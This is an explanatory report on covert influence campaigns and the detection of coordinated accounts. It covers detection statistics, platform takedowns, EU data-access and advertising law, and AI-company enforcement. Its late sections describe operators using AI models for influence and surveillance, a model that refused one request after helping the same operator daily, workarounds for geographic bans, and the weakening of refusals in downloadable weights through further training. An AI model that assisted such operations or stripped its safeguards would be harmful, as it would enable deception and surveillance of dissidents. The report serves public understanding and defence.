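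*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Russian-promoted think tank that published copied research under the names of real experts and created a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Its audiences were small, but OpenAI considers the apparently credible institution more significant than its reach because the operators could have expanded it later. That is possible, but it is a forecast, and companies that publish threat reports have some incentive to make their discoveries seem important.

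A better reason to question reach as a measure is that a campaign aimed at 18 lawmakers needs to persuade only a few of them, and a private briefing could do that without leaving a trace on social media. Surveillance doesn't depend on persuasion at all, so when an Iranian unit adds an opposition account to a watchlist, the list can cause harm even if nobody outside the security services reads it.

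One of the Chinese police reports described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Others claimed that harassment had made dissidents post less or stop entirely. OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims, but it found that X had restricted the account of Hui Bo, a dissident whom the operators said they had targeted with thousands of false complaints. Hui and another target, Li Ying, who runs the account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", were still posting in late November 2025.

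The Breakout Scale was not designed for these cases, and Anthropic gives its surveillance cases no rating. A useful measure would count the people on a list, estimate the share listed by mistake, and record what happened to those listed. For the Iranian analysis, only the number of accounts, 39, is public.

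## Detecting fake and coordinated accounts

People who look for covert campaigns use much the same network analysis as people who run them. They link accounts that behave alike, sort them into groups, and try to identify which groups are working together under false identities. People who map influence also need to find these accounts, which can make a person look more influential and a position more popular than they are. If someone pays for 20 fake accounts to reshare Carla's article in favor of the bus cut, her count rises from 1 reshare to 21, seven times Ben's 3, and the segment that favors the cut grows from 2 accounts to 22.

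### Scoring one account at a time

According to *TeleTwin* (2026), early researchers looked for individual bots, which are accounts run by software. A bot detector learns from accounts that people have labeled as bot or human, then scores new accounts on features such as profile details, posting times, wording and contacts. Botometer, from Indiana University, became the usual choice in social science.

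Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020). Over three months, they collected its scores for 4,134 English- and German-language accounts, in three sets of known bots and two of known humans. The scores were imprecise, especially outside English, and changed over time, so the same account could be classified as human one week and as a bot another. Even a very cautious cutoff misclassified some humans as bots and some bots as humans. Botometer's developers recommend comparing the distribution of scores across groups of accounts instead of labeling each one. This is sensible for estimating how automated a conversation is, but it doesn't help someone mapping a network decide whether to keep a particular account.

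Automation is also a poor sign of deceit. The bots in Ware and Siebenaller's map of Egypt only collected news, while many covert operations employ people. Bots that write with language models are harder to spot and have made simple clues such as follower counts and posting rates unreliable, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). Many researchers therefore now look for accounts that act together, whether people or software run them.

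### Inferring coordination from similar behavior

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for detecting coordinated accounts. The method links accounts that share suspiciously many traces, such as images, sequences of hashtags, retweets and posting times. In a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, the team linked accounts that retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance, according to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021).

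Sharing something rare is better evidence than sharing something popular. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, therefore multiply each account's use of an item by

ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is how many of them used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a web link that 500 people shared gets a weight of 1.1, and one that 5 people shared gets 5.3. Each account then has a list of weighted numbers, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if their lists are proportional.

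High similarity can still arise by chance, because two people who post constantly will both use most of the popular hashtags. Silva and colleagues therefore randomly reassign the items while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity about the same. They do this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels and count how often the similarity is at least as high as the real one. By chance alone, two accounts with 10 hashtag uses each typically have a similarity of about 0.2. With 500 uses each, it is above 0.9. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed similarity threshold would have treated them the same. But chance produced a value that high less than 1 percent of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90 percent of the time for the busier pair.

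The researchers combined this evidence across retweets, hashtags and web links, and across all of an account's partners. They tested the result on nine operations that Twitter had exposed. The last column shows how often their best-performing version rated an operator's account more suspicious than an ordinary user's. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Operation | Operators' accounts active enough to score | Correctly ranked pairs |
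|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | about 100% |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 97% |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 93% |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 of 3,658 | 88% |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 76% |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 67% |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 63% |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 60% |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 34% |

The method did worse than chance on Iran 6, rating ordinary users as more coordinated than the operators. Half of all the operators' accounts got no score because they had too little usable activity. The labels are also a problem because they come from Twitter's own removals, so the test measures how well the method finds the kind of account Twitter had already found.

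### Groups that appear by chance

Most detectors then look for clusters of similar accounts. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that the usual clustering methods return groups even when everyone acts independently. They searched data on 26 known operations for accounts that did the same things at nearly the same time. The search nearly always returned a group significantly denser than chance would produce, even when it had missed the operation.

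Whether accounts look coordinated also depends on how much similarity the analyst expects by chance. Fans who share a singer's new video within a minute of its release look coordinated if the analyst allows only for their daily routines, but not if the analyst also allows for the rush that follows any popular post. Iannucci and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which evidence of coordination between different states' operations disappeared once ordinary accounts were added for comparison.

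Small groups are hard to find even with a good definition of chance. Suppose k of n accounts are coordinating, and every pair of accounts has a p-value, the probability that chance would make the pair act at least as closely in time as it did. Score each pair as −ln(p) − 1. The average score is 0 for independent pairs and some higher number μ for coordinating ones. Across all pairs, the group adds k(k−1)μ/2 to the total, while chance typically moves the total by √(n(n−1)/2). The group starts to stand out when the first number exceeds the second, which happens when

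μ > √(2n(n−1)) / (k(k−1)) ≈ 1.4n/k²

Detecting 100 coordinating accounts among 10,000 with this simple sum requires a signal μ of about 1.4. Detecting 50 requires almost 6, so halving the group roughly quadruples the signal needed. Other tests can do better, but Iannucci and colleagues also derive a level below which no test is reliable. Combining evidence from several kinds of behavior lowers the required signal, and four independent kinds of equal strength halve it. The calculations assume that pairs of accounts are independent of one another, but pairs of real users who share friends and interests are not.

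### What a flag is worth

Coordinated accounts are rare, so many of the accounts a detector flags can be false positives, as with labels for other small groups. If 1 percent of 10,000 accounts are coordinated and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of both coordinated and uncoordinated accounts, it will flag 95 coordinated accounts and 495 uncoordinated ones.

| | Coordinated | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
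| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts (16 percent) are coordinated. Half the flags would be correct if the detector wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of ordinary accounts. Fake accounts of all kinds are more common than coordinated ones. Meta (2026) estimates that they made up about 5 percent of Facebook's daily users in late 2025, and at that rate half of the original detector's flags would be correct.

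Published tests can overstate how often flagged accounts really belong to influence operations. In the data that Silva and colleagues scored, about half the accounts belonged to operations. That share doesn't affect their ranking figures, but it does affect the proportion of flags that are correct, which would be far lower on a real platform, where such accounts are much rarer.

The best-known dispute over flagged accounts concerns Hamilton 68, a public dashboard launched in 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research and advocacy group. It showed the topics and links promoted by about 600 Twitter accounts that the group connected to Russian influence efforts. The group kept the list of accounts secret, and news outlets often cited the dashboard as a measure of what "Russian bots" were doing.

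Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary, often right-leaning users. The journalist Matt Taibbi published their internal emails in January 2023. Twitter counted 644 accounts on the list, 36 of them registered in Russia. The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as bots or as controlled by Russia. It had stated in its published method that the list included real people who amplified Russian themes, and the group said it had tried to correct journalists who misread it.

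The reply is fair when judged by the published method. Registration is also a weak test, because an operator can register an account from elsewhere. But a dashboard that mixes state accounts with sincere users can't show how much of a trend comes from each group, and because the list was secret, outsiders couldn't separate them.

### How much coordinated accounts spread

Finding coordinated accounts doesn't show that they matter. In *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) measured their influence in retweet cascades from the 2019 British general election by counting the ordinary accounts that had reshared directly from a coordinated one. If Ben were coordinated, his influence in Ana's first cascade would be 2, because Dev and Ella reshared from him. The researchers then calculated the highest count possible in each cascade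 if the coordinated accounts could have been anywhere in it.

Across 4,119 cascades with at least 15 accounts, coordinated accounts did poorly at spreading content. In the largest cascades, their direct resharers made up about 10 percent of the accounts, whereas simulations suggested that ideal placement could raise this to about 60 percent. The shortfall was partly because only about 1 percent of the accounts in those cascades were coordinated. They were also poorly positioned, falling far short of the same number of well-placed accounts and doing about as well as accounts placed at random. Di Marco and colleagues conclude that coordinated accounts may matter less to the spread of information than people expect.

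The finding depends on which accounts count as coordinated. The label was based on similar behavior, so it may include sincere party supporters who had no plan to place themselves well. The trees are also uncertain because they were reconstructed from follow links.

A follow-up, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, confirmed the British result but found a different one for state-backed operations that Twitter had identified. In simulations, operators' accounts in Ecuador and in most of the Iranian operations spread messages further than the same number of accounts chosen by k-core. Operators linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse.

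Beating k-core is a modest result because its picks overlap so much. The main simulations also used a 30 percent chance of a message passing along a link, more than 150 times the sharing rate in the Facebook experiment by Bakshy and colleagues, although other probabilities gave consistent results. The data set was built around the operators' own activity, which may make them look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole. So some operators were well placed among the people around them, but it is still unclear how far they spread anything beyond that group.

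### What a platform's report leaves out

Platforms can see more than public posts, and Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) shows how one platform uses that additional data. Meta identified generative AI use in every covert network it discloses in the report, from fake profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. It found the networks through behavior, technical traces and links between accounts, and concludes that these methods remain effective against operations that use AI.

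The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the report covers only networks that Meta caught. If behavioral signals exposed ten networks, the report would describe ten whether the signals had missed two others or two hundred. Meta found one network, the Russian-promoted think tank with the "sovereignty index", only after OpenAI shared information about it. Meta might have found it without the tip, but the case shows that detection can depend on what another company happens to see.

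Counts of removed accounts have the same gap. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed. Meta's estimate that 5 percent of daily users are fake is meant to cover accounts that are still active, but it presumably relies on reviewers recognizing the fakes.

Removing accounts may also change how the remaining operations are organized. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, have moved from one large operation to several smaller ones. One offshoot had 21 accounts and pages. By the arithmetic above, an outsider with only public data would have little chance of finding a group that small unless its members behaved almost identically. Meta also removed about 575,000 accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use later. Most were dormant,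 and accounts that haven't posted have no behavior to compare.

### Buying fakes to see what survives

Outsiders can measure how much fake activity a platform misses by placing some on it and tracking what happens. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, does this every year or so. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round. In autumn 2025, the researchers spent a few hundred euros on fake followers, likes, comments, shares and views for their own nonpolitical posts. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered the engagement.

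On average, about 76.5 percent of what the buyers ordered arrived within 72 hours, down from about 96 percent in 2024. They also bought comments on advertisements, and the platforms differed greatly on these.

| Platform | Comments on ads delivered within 72 hours, as a share of the order | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 340% | 22% | 84% |
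| X | 25% | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 21% | 55% | 56% |
| Facebook | under 1% | 39% | 79% |
| TikTok | 0% | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |
| VKontakte (Russian) | not tested | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 55% | 100% |

On Instagram, the sellers delivered more than three times what the researchers had paid for. No platform was consistently good or bad at stopping fake activity. TikTok, for example, let through no comments on ads but removed only 4 percent of the fake accounts.

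The last two columns matter most for mapping influence networks. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts and Bluesky removed more than half, but most of the fake engagement on VKontakte and all of it on Bluesky stayed online. Anyone who counts likes or reshares a month later will therefore include those from removed accounts, which nobody can inspect.

No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample of fakes that the researchers reported to it, and X removed 2.5 percent. When the researchers sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts directly, the fake activity on those posts disappeared, but similar activity on the other posts remained.

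These were cheap commercial bots. The results don't give a miss rate for state operations, which may work harder to hide, or for political posts, which platforms may watch more closely. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slow delivery as a sign of good defenses, but a seller might also spread an order over several days for its own reasons.

### Removing key spreaders, and who else gets removed

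If a few accounts spread most of a certain kind of content, removing them should reduce its reach. The best evidence comes from January 2021, when Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (*Nature*, 2024), Stefan McCabe and four coworkers studied the effects on a panel of more than 500,000 users. Sharing of links to unreliable sites fell, both because the removed accounts were gone and because their followers shared fewer of these links. Many other heavy sharers of misinformation left Twitter on their own.

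McCabe and his coworkers could not say how much of the fall the removals caused, because the attack and the end of the dispute over the election might also have changed what people posted at the time. The study measured sharing on one platform, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether the material moved elsewhere. Twitter removed these accounts mainly for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, and many of their owners were presumably real people, so the study also isn't evidence that bot detection works.

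Real people who organize are the hardest case for coordination detectors. Di Marco and colleagues note that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate, and that activists often coordinate openly under their own names. Suppose the defenders of Ana's bus route ask 50 residents to post the same link an hour before the council meets. All 50 will post it within minutes of one another, and almost nobody else will share it. Giving rare items more weight works well against covert networks, but it also makes a small local campaign look more suspicious than a national one.

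Meta's rules avoid part of this problem by requiring false identities as well as coordination. But deciding what counts as deception takes judgment, and Gleicher (2020) acknowledged for Meta in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that the line between acceptable and deceptive behavior isn't always clear. Across all kinds of content, about one in ten of Meta's removals is a mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Meta gives no equivalent figure for its takedowns of coordinated networks, which human investigators examine more closely.

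A mapmaker who deletes every flagged account before ranking the rest makes the same mistake on a smaller scale, and is most likely to remove the residents who organize. Timing matters as much as accuracy for the 50 bus riders. If a platform suspends their accounts on the evening of the meeting and restores them a week later, the council will already have voted.

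## Limits on data access, targeted advertising and AI services

Taking down fake accounts deals with a campaign that has already started, but platforms, lawmakers and AI companies can also interfere earlier by restricting the data that people collect to map influence networks, the advertisements they buy or the AI models they use. Most of these restrictions work less well against covert operators, who generally don't obey rules.

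### What X's prices stop

Academics used to collect millions of tweets for free. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access in 2023, and that a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts on its platforms.

X then sold access at flat rates of $200 or $5,000 a month. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that small customers now pay for what they use. X limits them to 3 million posts a month, and anyone who wants more needs an Enterprise contract. X's *How billing works* lists "complete data access" among the Enterprise options.

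Xpoz (2026), which sells social media data, advertises that resellers offer X's data for 90 to 99 percent less than X charges, at prices as low as $0.05 per 1,000 posts. If the lowest price goes with the largest discount, X charges about $5 per 1,000. The advertisement shows that a market for resold data exists, but it is weak evidence that the data is complete.

The table applies these figures to three projects from earlier sections.

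| Project | Posts | Time needed under X's monthly limit | Cost at $5 per 1,000 | Cost at $0.05 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian unit choosing accounts to monitor | 155,216 | 5% of one month's allowance | $776 | $8 |
| Smith and colleagues on the French election | 28.9 million | 10 months | $144,500 | $1,445 |
| Martin and colleagues on predicting cascades | 852 million | 24 years | $4.3 million | $42,600 |

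The price of data barely affects a security service that already knows which people or hashtags interest it, because it needs little data. Researchers who want to know how typical those people are need far more.

In 2024, X also stopped showing outsiders which posts someone has liked. This prevents them from using likes to predict traits, as Kosinski and colleagues did with Facebook Likes, but they can still see reshares and replies. Hiding follower lists would hinder influence mapping more, because Goel and colleagues' method of reconstructing cascades requires data on who follows whom, although DeVerna and colleagues' method requires only follower counts.

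According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky's data is open to everyone, TikTok requires researchers to apply, and X gives free access only for research that EU law covers. Bluesky's openness allowed researchers to study cascades on the platform, but it also makes the same data available to anyone who wants to compile a list of dissidents.

### Lawsuits against scrapers

Mapmakers who don't want to pay for data can scrape it, which means using a program to copy it from web pages. American courts have given platforms only partial help against scraping. In 2022 an appeals court ruled that hiQ, a company that analyzed LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the federal hacking law by scraping public pages. But a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

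Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. In January 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out, and Meta dropped the case. Another judge dismissed X's original complaint against Bright Data in May 2024.

X also sued a research group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published "The Disinformation Dozen", over its collection of X data. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Defendants in such cases have to pay for lawyers even if they win.

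In 2023, Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs over conduct much closer to covert mapping, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on more than 600,000 people. Courts can order a company like that to stop if it can be identified and located and has something to lose, but they have little power over an Iranian security unit.

### Research access under EU law

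The main attempt to restore access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Breaches can cost a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Researchers apply to the platform for public data and to a national regulator for non-public data, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, decides most cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

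Non-public data could answer questions that public posts can't. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* gives personalized recommendation histories as an example. Dev's history would show what was in his feed before he reshared Ana's post, and is close to the record that DeVerna and colleagues lacked.

Applicants for data access must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Marketing firms and most journalists would not qualify. Approved applicants may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public debate.

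The process has been slow. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not approved any applications and that researchers need a separate one for every platform, according to the summary in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). This requirement complicates research on campaigns that use several platforms.

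Access to public data varies by company. A tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute collects researchers' own reports of how their applications went. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that, in the tracker's data, X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to report, but that alone wouldn't explain such a large difference. Some platforms also rejected applications for reasons that the DSA does not allow.

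Researchers who are granted access still face limits besides the missing posts described earlier. Bekavac and Mayer found request limits as low as about 1,000 a week. For one Instagram post, the platform sent 236 pieces of information to an ordinary user's browser, but its research API provided 100 and its search page for researchers only 14. These limits persist partly because the DSA does not define "publicly accessible data", so each platform decides what counts.

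Meta also replaces account and post identifiers with its own. This protects users' privacy, but a researcher with a list of fake accounts from a threat report can't simply look them up.

The European Commission has started to enforce Article 40. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researcher access, and reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. In November 2026, Meta gave binding commitments on another part of its case, covering how users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

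### Do the limits hurt the wrong people?

Many researchers object that these restrictions hurt them more than they hurt governments and data brokers. The evidence mostly supports this objection for public posts. Weller noted that platforms told the EU their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers while regularly selling it. The two Iranian units were operating years after free access to Twitter ended. Some of the monitoring companies that Ohlberg describes have expanded to Western platforms while academics have been losing access.

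The objection is much weaker for data that was never public. Cambridge Analytica obtained most of its Facebook profiles through an app that collected information about the friends of people who used it. Facebook stopped giving apps this data in 2015 and would not give it to a developer today.

Nobody seems to have measured whether governments or marketers made fewer maps after 2023. The higher price presumably deters some small operators and hobbyists. The loss to research is well documented, but it is unknown how many of those deterred would have done harm.

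### Political advertising in the European Union

The EU limits targeting directly through a regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if the data came from the person concerned, who explicitly agreed to this use. Profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions, is illegal even with consent. Political advertisements must also name their sponsor in a label, and sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy them in the three months before a vote.

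Segments built from scraped posts fail this test because the people in them never gave consent. A campaign could still write to its own subscribers.

In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU around the time the rules took effect, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their decision affects far more people than the law does, because a party can't buy even an untargeted advertisement from them. Meta's ban also covers advertisements about social issues, so if Ana's town were in the EU, the group defending the bus route would probably have to do without Facebook advertisements. That would be harder on a new group than on a mayor with 50,000 followers.

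The withdrawal probably hasn't changed many votes. The best evidence is an experiment that Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and coworkers ran with Meta before the 2020 American election. They removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. Much of the advertising had gone to each party's own supporters, often to raise money. An EU-wide withdrawal could have different effects, because campaigns will spend the money elsewhere. Labels may not achieve much either, because Carrella and colleagues found that warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted messages.

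Fake accounts largely escape these rules. The regulation's definition of political advertising can include messages that a campaign spreads itself without paying a platform, but it exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and fake accounts pose as such people. Enforcement also depends on the companies that sell and publish advertisements. When 300 fake influencers post for free, these companies have no sale to refuse and no sponsor to name on a label. Regulators must then rely on the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks and on the platforms' own rules against false identities.

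### Inferred political opinions

European data protection law applies to the map as well as to advertisements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban can cover data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. Exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have "manifestly made public". The second exception plausibly covers Carla's post in favor of the bus cut, but it is much harder to apply to a party preference that software guessed from the post.

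The DSA is stricter than the GDPR about advertisements on platforms. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, even if a GDPR exception would allow the processing. The board also wants platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has chosen a feed that isn't based on profiling. Both points restrict what platforms do with their own data, but they don't prevent an outsider from building a profile from public posts.

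People also have trouble enforcing their rights against profiles they don't know about. Even those who know who profiled them may not get compensation. An Austrian man sued over the upset he felt when he learned that the national postal service had used an algorithm to infer that he had a strong affinity with a political party he disliked. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle someone to compensation, although the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The GDPR also doesn't cover national security work, and a European regulator can do little to a company in Beijing that ignores it.

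### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. These conditions are hard to meet in cases of political persuasion. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested was deceptive by design, but it moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, which a regulator would struggle to call significant harm.

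The Act separately treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. It excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as campaign-organizing software. A ranked list of key spreaders probably falls under that exclusion, while a chatbot that argues with voters doesn't. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports new transparency obligations under the Act and revised compliance timelines under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

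### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal limits on political targeting, and the First Amendment would make them hard to defend in court. Federal election rules require disclaimers on many of campaigns' paid online advertisements and bar foreigners from spending money on elections.

Privacy law does little to stop American campaigns from inferring voters' politics from their posts and targeting them accordingly. The main limits are the platforms' own rules. California's privacy law, one of the strictest in the country, lists religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive but not political opinions. It also exempts much publicly available information, and it regulates businesses rather than campaigns.

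### Refusals and bans by AI companies

AI companies' rules are in some ways stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on political content that year but kept its bans on deceptive uses and on targeting voters. The companies enforce these rules by training models to refuse prohibited requests, monitoring how people use the models, and banning accounts.

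Legitimate and harmful mapping look alike, so the company has to infer the purpose from the context. Social scientists routinely count who reshares whom, and the Iranian unit did the same.

Refusals had uneven results in Anthropic's own cases. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused what Anthropic calls the operation's most aggressive request, to name real individuals as militants so that security forces would act against them, but it had helped the same operator produce scripts and posts daily. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused some requests and only partly refused others, and the operator kept building the platform. Refusals seem to work best against requests that are plainly dangerous on their own, but mapping consists mostly of small tasks that are not plainly dangerous.

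AI providers often detect misuse late. A French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its fake news sites by the time Anthropic reported banning it. Users can also get around geographic restrictions. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but it has banned a group of accounts that very likely originated there.

Sharing information helps because each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. In the French case, it published a technical identifier that ties about 70 seemingly independent sites to one account, so that other companies could act against the sites.

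It is unclear whether the bans reduced persuasion. Anthropic says that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, but many would probably have failed to find one anyway. Neither company has published a systematic account of what banned operators did next. Even a successful ban on a surveillance operation leaves the operator with the lists and dossiers the model has already produced.

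Anthropic found none of these influence or surveillance cases on its Fable and Mythos models. This could be because those models have better safeguards, because operators did not need a stronger model, or because Anthropic missed the misuse.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these defenses work only if the request passes through the company's computers. Users of an openly downloadable model can run it on their own machines because they have a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The developer can't see their requests, ban their accounts or recall the copies. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

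Downloadable models are good enough for much of this work. GPT-4 could already infer Reddit users' traits in 2023, and downloadable models have since surpassed it. Covert operators already use them, according to the New York Times investigation and the Chinese police reports.

Researchers can inspect open models, repeat one another's experiments on a fixed version, and analyze private data without sending it to a company. A ban would sacrifice these benefits, and it would come too late to stop covert operators because existing copies would keep working.

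Bans by AI companies still have some value. They force operators to find another model and sometimes to run it themselves, which takes skill and money. They also expose campaigns that nobody else had noticed. Companies lose that evidence when an operator moves to a private model, so a fall in the number of cases they report could mean either less misuse or more misuse that they cannot see.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the companies' claims. Peers notes that in August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine and added it to the services with the heaviest DSA duties. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that all three services in its title have until the end of December 2026 to comply. Researchers could then ask OpenAI for data on risks to elections, though the procedure for such requests had produced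 no approvals by September.
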